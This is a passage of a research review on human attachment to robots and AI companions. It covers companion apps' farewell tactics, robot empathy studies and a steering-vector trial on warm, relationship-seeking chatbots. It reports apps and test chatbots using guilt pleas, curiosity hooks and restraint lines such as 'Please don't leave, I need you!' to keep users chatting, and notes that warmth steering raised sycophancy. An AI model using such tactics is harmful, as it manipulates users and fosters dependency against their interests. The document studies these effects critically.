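The often-repeated average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31 per cent. De Freitas's 2026 paper describes the same audit as covering five major platforms, all of which used such tactics. It leaves out Flourish, the sixth, which did not use them. Flourish is run by a public benefit corporation and is evidence that a companion app can let people leave. The other apps used the tactics after only four exchanges, so they did not wait for a long relationship to form before trying to keep a user.

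To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Messages sent |
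|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A wish for a calm and peaceful day | – | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Curiosity hook | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 19.8% | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 |
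| Plea of need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 |

(The remaining 3 per cent of manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye, and the experiment left this tactic out.)

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook. The plea of need, the tactic most like what NAO and Robovie said, had the smallest effect. People stayed about 26 seconds longer than after the neutral reply and sent less than one message on average.

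Some of this difference may come from the choice of comparison. A wish for a peaceful day closes a conversation, whereas the other replies all invite a response. The experiment did not include an ordinary friendly question, such as what the user was having for dinner, which might also have kept people talking.

### The wish to give care

De Freitas proposes an explanation for why signs of need should work, which he calls caregiving-system capture. A companion app can appeal to a user's caregiving system as well as her attachment system. After comforting her for weeks, it claims to be in distress when she tries to leave. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her.

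Two predictions follow from his account, and neither has been tested. If researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, those people should stay longer when it pleads with them. And where companions displace human contact, feelings of responsibility and guilt should explain part of the displacement, even after researchers control for how much comfort people get from the app. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer others to look after.

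The experiment with Jessie gives the account little support. If pleas work by making people want to give care, guilt should have helped to explain why people stayed, and it didn't. One participant did reassure Jessie with "You have been more than enough", which looks like caregiving, but another answered the plea by pointing out, with a "lol", that Jessie was about to stop existing. But this isn't a fair test, since people seldom feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes earlier. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that such a short acquaintance would produce much guilt.

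De Freitas also claims that companions draw on the caregiving system, a feature he describes as largely absent from other attachment targets. His comparison table contradicts this, since it lists the same feature for pets and humans. The claim holds for celebrities and inanimate objects such as a treasured coat, but the table has no column for robots.

People's responses to robots fit the caregiving account fairly well. Eight of the people who spared NAO felt sorry for it, and Genie Boutchia felt guilty about her oldest AIBO. Children in the Robovie study were readier to give the robot care than to seek care from it. Of these children, 81 per cent said they would feel a need to comfort Robovie if it told them it was sad, while 55 per cent thought they might go to it for comfort when they were sad.

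Well before today's companion apps, the sociologist Sherry Turkle argued that people grow attached to what they nurture, so a robot or toy can win their affection by prompting them to care for it. She calls such machines "relational artifacts", and Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship* includes research robots, humanoid dolls and virtual creatures among them. Since virtual creatures have no physical body, this way of winning affection doesn't require one, and it predates language agents.

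Companion apps seem to differ from robots in the kind of care users give them. A Roomba's owner can finish cleaning its brushes. When a companion app claims to be lonely, the user can only offer more conversation, and there is no obvious point at which she has given enough. A company that makes money from engagement has a reason to keep it that way.

### Does the effect of a plea carry over?

In a narrow sense it does. A plea makes people slower to end an encounter with either a robot or a language agent. But closing a chat window is a much smaller step than switching off a robot that claims to be scared, or one whose memory will supposedly be lost forever. Deleting an account would be a closer comparison. A company could test this by showing Character.AI's warning to half of the people about to delete their accounts and a plain confirmation to the rest. Until someone does, the stronger prediction,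 that pleas will stop people from getting rid of a language agent for good, remains open.

The extra time people spent with Jessie is poor evidence of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants had replied at least once after a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent replied politely, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent reacted negatively. Everyone was curious after the hook about "one more thing", but almost no one was after the plea of need, where just over half of the replies were polite and a fifth were hostile. In the statistical analysis, anger helped to explain why people wrote more but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither.

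In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This counts against the idea that the hook depends on a bond, although ten more minutes would hardly create one. The researchers did not repeat the test with the plea.

Pleading may even drive people away. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them one of the farewells. The plea of need raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the curiosity hook did not raise it. Someone attached to a companion would presumably want to come back to it.

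These were all reactions to a new or imaginary companion. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may well stay because she is worried about it. Researchers could test this by trying the plea on long-term users, once from their own companion and once from an equally capable one they had just met, to see whether only their own companion's plea keeps them from leaving.

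## What do a name, a life story and a shared history add?

A companion someone has used for a year may be no more capable than a new one, but it has a name, perhaps a life story, and a shared history with that person. Any of these could explain the person's attachment to it.

Soldiers and Roomba owners who grew fond of their robots often named them. The fondness seems to have come first among the soldiers Carpenter interviewed, who were more likely to name a robot the longer they had worked with it. But the crew that lost Danielle seems to have voted on names for robots it hardly knew. Field studies cannot show whether a name increases fondness, because people who choose to name a robot may differ from people who don't. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides which robots get a name.

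### Striking Frank

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to hit a small robot with a mallet. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a toy that looks and moves like an insect. Participants first watched it on a table, where it either ran about or lay still. Some then read a short text about it. The experimenter put the toy on a board with a hidden magnet to hold it in place, handed the participant a mallet and ordered them to strike.

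One text introduced the toy as Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had been excited since playing with some other bugs the week before. The experimenter told these participants to strike "Frank". The other text gave the toy a past but no name. It described "this object" as having been around the lab for a few months, getting out of the building the week before and behaving oddly ever since. A third group read no text.

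People who had read nothing hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average. Those who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the nameless object for 6.1. Hesitation times did not differ significantly between the two stories, so the name, the personality and the favourite colour had no measurable effect beyond that of a few sentences about the toy's past. Nobody was given the name without a story, so the experiment cannot show what a name does alone.

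The evidence for an overall effect of the stories is weak. Darling and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Both results were barely statistically significant, and neither would have been with the more usual two-sided test. The effect was much clearer when the toy had lain still: people hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. When it had been moving, the times were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that the Hexbug's simple movements may have disappointed people whom the story had led to expect more.

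Reading may also explain the extra seconds, since the comparison group had no text and people who have just put down a sheet of paper may need a moment before they start a new task. The results on empathy count against this, because reading alone should have slowed unsympathetic people just as much. Participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and those in the upper half for *empathic concern*, a tendency to feel compassion for others, had hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 in the lower half. Among people who had seen the toy lie still, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation if they had read a story (0.37) but not if they hadn't (–0.12).

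Darling put this result more strongly in an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, saying that highly empathic people "responded hugely" and that the others "didn't care either way". The difference in how stories affected the two groups was only just statistically significant, and it was based on about 50 people.

People may also hesitate for reasons other than sympathy. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) told people to hit Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, stopped them as they stood up to do it, and asked what had been going through their minds. In the 65 interviews they analysed, some people felt sympathy for the robot, but people also worried about the cost, doubted that the mallet was real, needed time to take in the instruction, or felt pressure from the experimenter. Cost should matter less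 with a toy cheap enough for Darling and colleagues to give one to every participant, but the other reasons could apply to Frank too.

### Descriptions of a robot in the room

Later experiments suggest that a description works best on people who have little else to judge by. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) showed people online a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions, written to convey the same facts but suggest more or less of a mind. The description suggesting more of a mind raised ratings of the robot's mind from 2.1 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, a fairly large effect. In a second online experiment, videos of NAO behaving sociably also raised the ratings. The researchers then combined the descriptions and behaviours in a laboratory, where people played a puzzle game with a real NAO. Neither effect appeared. The researchers suspect that a single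 detail stands out more in a picture or video, which shows only part of an encounter, than it does in person. Darling's stories similarly lost most of their effect once people had seen the toy move.

A humanlike description can even make people less willing to help a robot. Onnasch and Roesler (2019), in *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, gave people either a humanlike or a functional description of NAO before they worked on a task with it, and later asked them to donate money to save it from malfunctioning. Those who had read the humanlike description were less willing to give. In a second study, where people were told how useful the robot was for the task, this difference disappeared. The humanlike description did not make the robot seem more human in either study. Participants may have mainly considered whether the robot was worth repairing, which a description of its personality would not have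 helped them judge.

The content of a story matters as well. Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024), in *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, had a robot tell 220 online participants a sad, funny or neutral story while it became steadily worse at a shopping task. The sad story made people more willing to help it. It may have aroused the same pity as NAO's plea, in which case a life story works partly by giving people something to feel sorry about. Participants also gave up nothing by offering help in an online study.

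Of these later robot experiments, the one closest to a test of naming involved a team's name. The University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* reports that teams of people and robots moved water bottles, and that people became attached to their robots when the experiment encouraged them to identify with the robot or the team. One group also invented a team name, and its people and robots wore matching jerseys, but this made only a marginally significant difference.

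A robot's life story can make people more sympathetic to it for a few minutes, especially if they are sympathetic by nature and have seen little of the robot. A name has no demonstrated effect of its own. It is more likely a sign that someone already feels something for a robot, or expects to, than the cause of that feeling.

### Names and personas in language agents

Experiments on chatbots have also tended to change the name together with something else. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) summarises a 2018 experiment by Araujo in which some people talked to a chatbot called Jamie that wrote informally, and others to one with a machine-like name that wrote formally. Jamie seemed more human and gave people a stronger sense of social presence, which was associated with a stronger emotional connection to the company behind it. But the informal writing alone may have produced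 these effects, and feeling connected to a company is very different from being attached to its chatbot.

Borges and Gill also describe research by Seeger and colleagues, who grouped a chatbot's humanlike cues into three kinds: identity (a name, a gender, references to itself), wording (small talk, politeness) and nonverbal signals (emoticons, typing indicators). Nonverbal signals made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with identity or wording cues. A name may likewise do little alone but make other cues more believable. This effect would be hard to detect in an experiment that changed only the name.

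Borges and Gill wanted to know when a personalised agent stops feeling like a tool. Borges used Anthropic's model Claude to build an agent called Liv during a two-week ski holiday. He gave it an avatar, a phone number and a personality based on his own messages and humour, and used it for two months in WhatsApp and Signal group chats with his friends. He found himself arguing with it about his calendar on a chairlift, with his gloves off in the freezing cold. "She's a tool, I keep telling myself," he wrote. "She doesn't feel like one." One friend asked Liv in a group chat why it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby, and Borges and Gill report that the friend was hurt.

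From this experience and 12 interviews with people in the chats, they propose six *identity markers* that turn a tool into an entity in its user's eyes:

- a name
- a visual identity
- a place in the user's contacts
- a personality drawn from a particular person
- membership of the user's group chats
- persistence from one conversation to the next

They think an agent's place in someone's social life now matters more than how human it appears on the screen. They argue that Heyselaar's failure to find politeness towards a desktop computer fits this view, because people who are used to computers may need stronger cues before they respond socially.

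The idea is plausible, but Liv had all six markers at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Borges and Gill also hold that the change does not depend on how capable the model is. Their own example makes this hard to accept, since Liv had phoned a restaurant, cleared up a misheard name and booked a table in three minutes. An agent with the same name and avatar that could do none of this might have remained a toy. Borges and Gill leave controlled experiments to future work. Making something oneself may strengthen a bond, but the friend evidently expected a social response from Liv without having built or set up the agent.

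People can treat an agent as an entity without believing that it is a person. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, a combination the researchers call *bounded personhood*. Carpenter's soldiers wavered similarly. Replika lets users choose a name and an appearance for their companion, whereas ChatGPT has a product name, yet people confided in both. So a personal name is probably not necessary for a bond with a language agent, but it is still unclear whether having one strengthens the bond.

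A language agent can sustain an invented life story better than a Hexbug can, because it can keep up the story in conversation and need not disappoint people by moving like a toy. But its user will soon have many hours of conversation to judge it by. If the robot experiments are a guide, the story should matter less as she gets to know the agent.

### What makes one machine irreplaceable?

A real shared past differs from an invented one because it belongs to a particular pair. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults about objects they cherished, mostly soft toys. Five were attached to the specific object and their history with it. One of these objects was a stuffed dog that a woman's partner had made by hand in memory of her dead miniature pinscher. A sixth participant would have accepted a replacement for her aubergine toy if it had the same form. For the other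 three, the object mattered because it stood for a story or for a relationship with someone else.

Jiang and colleagues then built Deco, an app that turns such an object into a talking companion with memories of its life with the owner. In a study of 25 people, Deco scored higher on all six measures of companionship than a personalised companion without a physical counterpart. This fits the idea that an agent can inherit a person's bond with an object. But Deco also had a simulated life of its own on the phone and a link to an object in the room, so we can't attribute its higher scores to shared history alone.

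Robots allow a much cleaner test, which Khan and Blagrove set out. Biologists who study bonds between animals can offer an animal its partner and a stranger, but the stranger always differs in other ways as well. They cannot make two identical voles or move one vole's past into the other, but researchers can do both with robots. A researcher could offer an owner four robots: her own; her own with its memory of her erased; an identical unit with a copy of that memory; and an identical unit that has never interacted with her. The researcher could also load her own robot with the memory of someone else's household.

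If an owner prefers an identical robot with her robot's memory copied onto it to her own robot with its memory erased, she is attached to a character, which can move from one body to another. If she chooses her own robot even when the copy has all of its memories, she is attached to that particular machine. Khan and Blagrove count only the second kind of attachment as *selectivity*, a preference for one particular partner over an equally capable substitute.

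They regard Sony's withdrawal of support for the AIBO in 2014 as an accidental version of this test, because owners paid other companies to keep their old dogs running instead of upgrading. But the test was weak, because Sony had no newer model to sell until 2018. Before then, owners who wanted a working AIBO had to have their own repaired or buy a used one. Genie Boutchia's refusal to sell Lila is better evidence, though it concerns one person.

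The strictest version of the test makes little sense for a hosted language agent, which has no body of its own and runs on a model that serves many users at once. A copy with the same model and the same stored conversations would behave like the original, so a user could prefer one only if she was told which was which. A more useful test would vary the model and the stored history separately, by offering her the familiar model without its memories and a different model with them. Companies have come close to this when they changed a companion's persona, and some users grieved, but the companies did not assign those changes at random.

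### Memory on file

The four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shared history can easily be moved from one model to another. About half of the 1,996 participants talked to a model with access to their past chats. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarized the facts, preferences and feelings the person had mentioned, the advice they had received and anything the AI had told them about itself. The researchers then added the summaries to the instructions of a different model, Llama, which held the next conversation.

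A shared history looks like a relationship to the user. An agent that greets her by name and asks how her sister's operation went seems to have been thinking about her, but any other model with the same notes could ask the same question. Khan and Blagrove warn that this makes selectivity easy to fake. A user may well prefer an agent that has her history because it is convenient, much as a patient prefers a doctor who has her file. That preference doesn't show a bond with that particular agent.

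Participants in the trial noticed the memory. When they were asked on a 100-point scale whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those with the memory averaged 83.6 and those without it averaged 33. But memory made no measurable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI. It moved their view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

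Kirk and colleagues suggest that warm, friendly models create an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a friendlier model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a colder one. But this difference is small next to the 50-point gap in perceived memory, so the illusion probably didn't hide the whole effect of real personalisation. The AI may also have had few chances to use its memory, because the conversations lasted five to ten minutes, participants picked their subjects from a menu, and half of the participants debated government policy. Four weeks may be too short for an AI to remember much that matters to someone.

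The robot studies suggest another reason. Danielle and the Roombas remembered nothing about the people who were fond of them. Only the soldiers and owners remembered their shared history, and that was enough for them to grow attached. Participants whose AI started afresh each day also remembered their four weeks of conversations, so the trial tested whether the machine's memory matters, not whether a shared past does.

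It also measured appeal, and a partner can become irreplaceable without becoming more appealing. Memory might matter mainly when someone loses it. No participant got used to an AI that remembered them and then found that it had forgotten everything. To test this, a company could give users memory for several months, switch it off for a random half of them for a week, and offer everyone an equally capable alternative. If the users who lost memory were much more willing to switch, the stored history would have been keeping them from leaving, even though it had never made the agent more likeable.

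## How much of the bond comes from being answered?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the way an AI replied increased its appeal more than its memory of past conversations, which made almost no difference. Psychologists would expect this, because they consider *responsiveness* central to human closeness. A responsive partner's replies show that they understand, accept and care about what the other person has said. A Roomba that turns round when it hits a chair leg is reacting, but it isn't responsive in this sense.

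Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues explain in *What robots can teach us about intimacy* (2016) that a caregiver becomes a safe haven and a secure base by responding when someone is upset. A caregiver who was always nearby but never responded would not become either one.

Psychologists measure responsiveness by asking the person who spoke whether she felt understood. The score doesn't depend on whether her partner understood her, so a machine can score well without understanding anything. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues note in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that Replika is advertised as "here to make you feel HEARD". They also cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week and talked with them empathetically for about ten minutes. After four weeks, the people they called were less lonely.

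### A robot that nods

Birnbaum and colleagues tested whether a robot could make people feel understood. Their robot, Travis, is 28 centimetres tall and looks vaguely like a creature, but has no face. They asked 102 students in Israel to describe a current problem to it in three parts, supposedly to test a speech-comprehension algorithm. Travis faced some students, swayed gently, nodded as they spoke and answered each part with a sentence on a tablet, such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". With the others, it kept still and only asked them to go on. The researchers used text because they thought a robotic voice might put people off. A hidden operator picked the sentences from stock phrases and adjusted them where necessary.

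Students who met the responsive robot felt more understood, validated and cared for, averaging 3.2 on a five-point scale against 1.9 for the other students. Two judges who watched the recordings found that they also smiled, leaned in and kept eye contact more, though they revealed no more about themselves. When asked whether they would like the robot's company when alone or during something stressful, such as dental treatment, they averaged 2.2 and the other students 1.8. That difference is only just statistically significant, and 2.2 is near the bottom of the scale, so few students can have been keen to have the robot with them.

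In a second experiment, 74 single students told the robot Travis about a recent dating experience that had made them feel attractive. The responsive version answered with phrases like "Wow, that's really great!" Each student then recorded a two-minute video introducing themselves to potential partners, which most people find stressful, and rated how attractive they would seem to someone watching. Those who had talked to the responsive robot gave themselves 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the others. Students' ratings of the robot's responsiveness statistically accounted for the difference. Birnbaum and colleagues conclude that a robot can work as a secure base.

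A simpler explanation is that people feel more attractive after hearing that their love life sounds great than after telling the story and getting no reply. Neither experiment included a group without a robot, so the silent Travis may have lowered people's confidence instead of the responsive one raising it. A robot that nods and sways may also seem more alive than a motionless one, whatever it writes. Birnbaum and colleagues kept the silent robot still because people may take any movement as a response. Still, the experiments show that a few stock phrases and some nodding were enough to make people feel heard.

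### Ten conversations with Pepper

Each student met Travis only once, for up to seven minutes. *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) followed 39 adults in Britain who talked to the humanoid robot Pepper ten times over five weeks, by video call from home. In each call, Pepper asked three questions about everyday matters such as work, friends or health, and replied with phrases like "I am sorry to hear that". A hidden experimenter chose the replies by pressing buttons.

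People told Pepper more as the weeks passed. Their average answer grew by about five words per session, from around 50 words to around 95. They also found Pepper warmer and more comforting over time, and reported less loneliness. Their mood was usually better after a conversation than before it. Laban and colleagues replicated the findings in 2025 with people who care for a relative or friend.

The study had no unresponsive version of Pepper for comparison, so the improvement may have had little to do with Pepper's replies. People often talk more freely once they are used to a task. Only one participant lived alone, so the results are also weak evidence about isolated people.

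People don't always grow closer to a machine as they spend more time with it. Laban and colleagues describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates today's language models, seven times over three weeks. They felt less friendship towards it with time and described it as predictable. Pepper's stock phrases were almost as predictable, but Pepper mostly asked questions and listened. Laban and colleagues designed the conversations this way because listening demands less of a robot's limited conversational skills than a two-way chat does.

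### Feeling heard by a chatbot

Language agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change how a chatbot replies without changing the underlying model. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues did this with 1,381 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie, like the one in the farewell experiments. Another was a general assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional. The third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants rated their loneliness before and after the chat, then rated how heard they felt and how well the chatbot performed, for instance at keeping track of the conversation. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

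| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Felt heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Grammar, sums and units only | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did. De Freitas and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this difference was due to other variables, and attributed about 6.1 points to feeling heard. The paper reports 2.7 points for performance in this comparison and 1.2 in the comparison with the most limited chatbot, but these two figures seem to be swapped. Each figure should be proportional to the gap between the two chatbots' performance ratings, and the companion outscored the limited chatbot by 31 points but the assistant by only 13.

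With the figures swapped, feeling heard mattered about five times as much as performance in the comparison with the assistant, mostly because the companion scored so much higher than the assistant on feeling heard. The difference per point was smaller. Ten extra points of feeling heard went with about 1.3 more points of relief, compared with about 0.9 for ten extra points of performance.

The researchers randomly assigned which chatbot each participant used, but not how heard the participant felt. Participants rated how heard and how lonely they felt at the same time, just after the conversation, so someone who already felt less lonely may have judged the chatbot more kindly. Every message from the assistant was also labeled as AI-generated, while the companion's messages were not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a caring manner relieves loneliness, but weaker evidence that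 it does so by making people feel heard.

The relief doesn't seem to build up. In another experiment, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during each session, with the largest drop on the first day. But over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast among 362 people who only filled in the questionnaire. De Freitas later described the benefit as acute rather than durable.

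It is also unclear whether the AI companion reduces loneliness as well as a person does. In a smaller experiment, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, and so did 15 minutes of online chat with a stranger. Each group had only about 50 people, too few to establish that the two are equally good. De Freitas cites a later study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

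### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment over a month, which is more direct than measuring loneliness before and after a chat, since loneliness is not a measure of a bond. They used a *steering vector* to vary the AI's manner by degrees instead of comparing a caring chatbot with an uncaring one.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Partway through, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to that state while the model is working:

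*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of *v* the researchers add. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 they add one copy of *v*, which makes the model warm and relationship-seeking. It jokes, claims feelings and experiences, talks about itself and seems invested in the user. At λ = –1 they subtract one copy, and the model becomes cold and formal.

To find the right *v*, Kirk and colleagues used nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. The training changed only *v*, never the model. For each example, the computer chose at random whether to add *v* (*d* = +1) or subtract it (*d* = –1), and adjusted *v* to make this quantity as large as possible:

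log σ( *d*β (Δwarm – Δcold) )

Here Δwarm is the change that steering makes to the log-probability of the warm reply, and Δcold is the same for the cold reply. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the steered model can move from the original. The quantity grows as the warm reply becomes more likely relative to the cold one when *d* is +1, and as the reverse happens when *d* is –1, so a single vector learns to steer in both directions.

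Written instructions such as "be friendly" would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher values of λ made the model seem steadily warmer without making it less coherent.

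Turning up the dial also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 37 per cent at λ = –1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = +1.5. People who grew attached to the warm versions may have been responding partly to the model's agreement with them.

### Four weeks of conversation

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI with or without a memory, one of five λ settings (–1, –0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), and a subject, which was either personal and emotional matters or British policy. Participants talked to the AI every weekday, and about nine in ten of those who started finished. Another 1,506 people had a single session and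 answered further questions about a month later.

The main comparison sets the two warm settings against the two cold ones, averaged over the month.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
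| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |

*Perceived understanding* combines three ratings of how far people felt connected to the AI, felt understood by it, and felt that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. *Separation distress* is a single end-of-week rating of how far people agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were finished. The warm models produced more sadness than the cold ones, and pay can't explain the difference because everyone received the same £12 an hour. Some people may still have been sorry to see an enjoyable, paid study end.

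Memory mostly made no difference to attachment, and the subject of the conversations mattered more. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and this gap widened over the month. Part of the gap comes from the questions, which covered whether people wanted to talk to the AI about their problems between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. People who debated government policy with the AI had less personal advice to act on.

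Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in what people did. After the last session, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44 per cent said goodbye, and these people had reported far more separation distress than the rest (66 points against 36). But goodbyes were also fairly common at the coldest setting, so on average people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm models than to the cold ones. Some people may have said goodbye to the coldest AI out of politeness. Nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye at that setting felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

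### Why moderate warmth did best

Attachment did not keep rising with the dose. Of the five settings, λ = 0.5 produced the most attachment, and the warmest setting produced less. Kirk and colleagues described this with a curve that has three terms in λ:

attachment = *a* + *b*λ – *c*λ² – *d*λ³

where *b*, *c* and *d* are all positive numbers (*d* here is unrelated to the coin toss above). The term *b*λ on its own would give a straight line, with more attachment for every increase in warmth. The other two terms pull the curve down on the warm side, but hardly at all when λ is small, because squaring or cubing a small fraction makes it much smaller. At λ = 0.1, λ² is 0.01 and λ³ is 0.001. As λ approaches 1, the three powers become equal and the negative terms catch up.

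With invented values of 8, 5 and 4 for *b*, *c* and *d*, and leaving out the constant *a*, the sums come out like this:

| λ | 8λ | –5λ² | –4λ³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –1 | –8 | –5 | +4 | –9 |
| –0.5 | –4 | –1.25 | +0.5 | –4.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +4 | –1.25 | –0.5 | +2.25 |
| 1 | +8 | –5 | –4 | –1 |

The slope of the curve at any point is *b* – 2*c*λ – 3*d*λ². It equals *b* at λ = 0, so a little warmth always helps, and it shrinks as λ grows. The curve peaks where the slope reaches zero, which is at exactly 0.5 in this example (8 – 5 – 3 = 0). The peak falls within the range people experienced only if 2*c* + 3*d* is larger than *b*. Otherwise, the negative higher terms only flatten the curve before λ reaches 1. Because the trial used only five settings, the true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5.

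Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at the warmest setting to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims to have had life experiences may likewise seem false. Companies' models were already close to the peak. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, and scores were rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. Colder models are a possible remedy for unhealthy attachment, but a company that tests its models for what users prefer has little reason to choose one.

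### Wanting and liking

People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warm models lost about 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings for the cold models. Fading novelty, which is familiar from robot research, could explain the warm models' decline, but it alone would not make curt, formal models more engaging over time.

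Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions. It rose faster with warmer models, though this difference was barely statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing after it has stopped being fun. In the trial, liking for the warm models declined while signs of wanting grew.

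Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades as attachment deepens in a long marriage, and that this isn't considered addiction. But they point out that partners in a good relationship also come to feel better understood. In the trial, people became sadder to leave the AI while feeling that it understood them less. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer models.

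Even so, the comparison with addiction is strained. Sadness that something has ended isn't the same as a craving for it, and most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. Liking for the warm models also fell by only about 3 points over the month, and people still found them more engaging than the cold ones at the end.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking for the AI and distress at separation had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45 per cent, and both had fallen for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the AI more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23 per cent liked it less but were sadder to leave, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person falls into this last group for every 23 who talk to a warm model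 instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discuss personal matters with a warm model instead of debating policy with a cold one. Because the sorting ignores the size of the change, the group includes people whose feelings barely moved, so it is better evidence of a tendency across many people than of dependency in a quarter of them.

### No lasting benefit

If warm AI met a social need, people who used it for a month should have been better off than people who used a cold model. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contacts before and after the trial, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The difference in social health was 0.04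 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A trial of this size would have detected even a modest benefit of warmth.

Warm models slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over time. In the loneliness experiments, people likewise felt relief after each session, but the gains did not accumulate.

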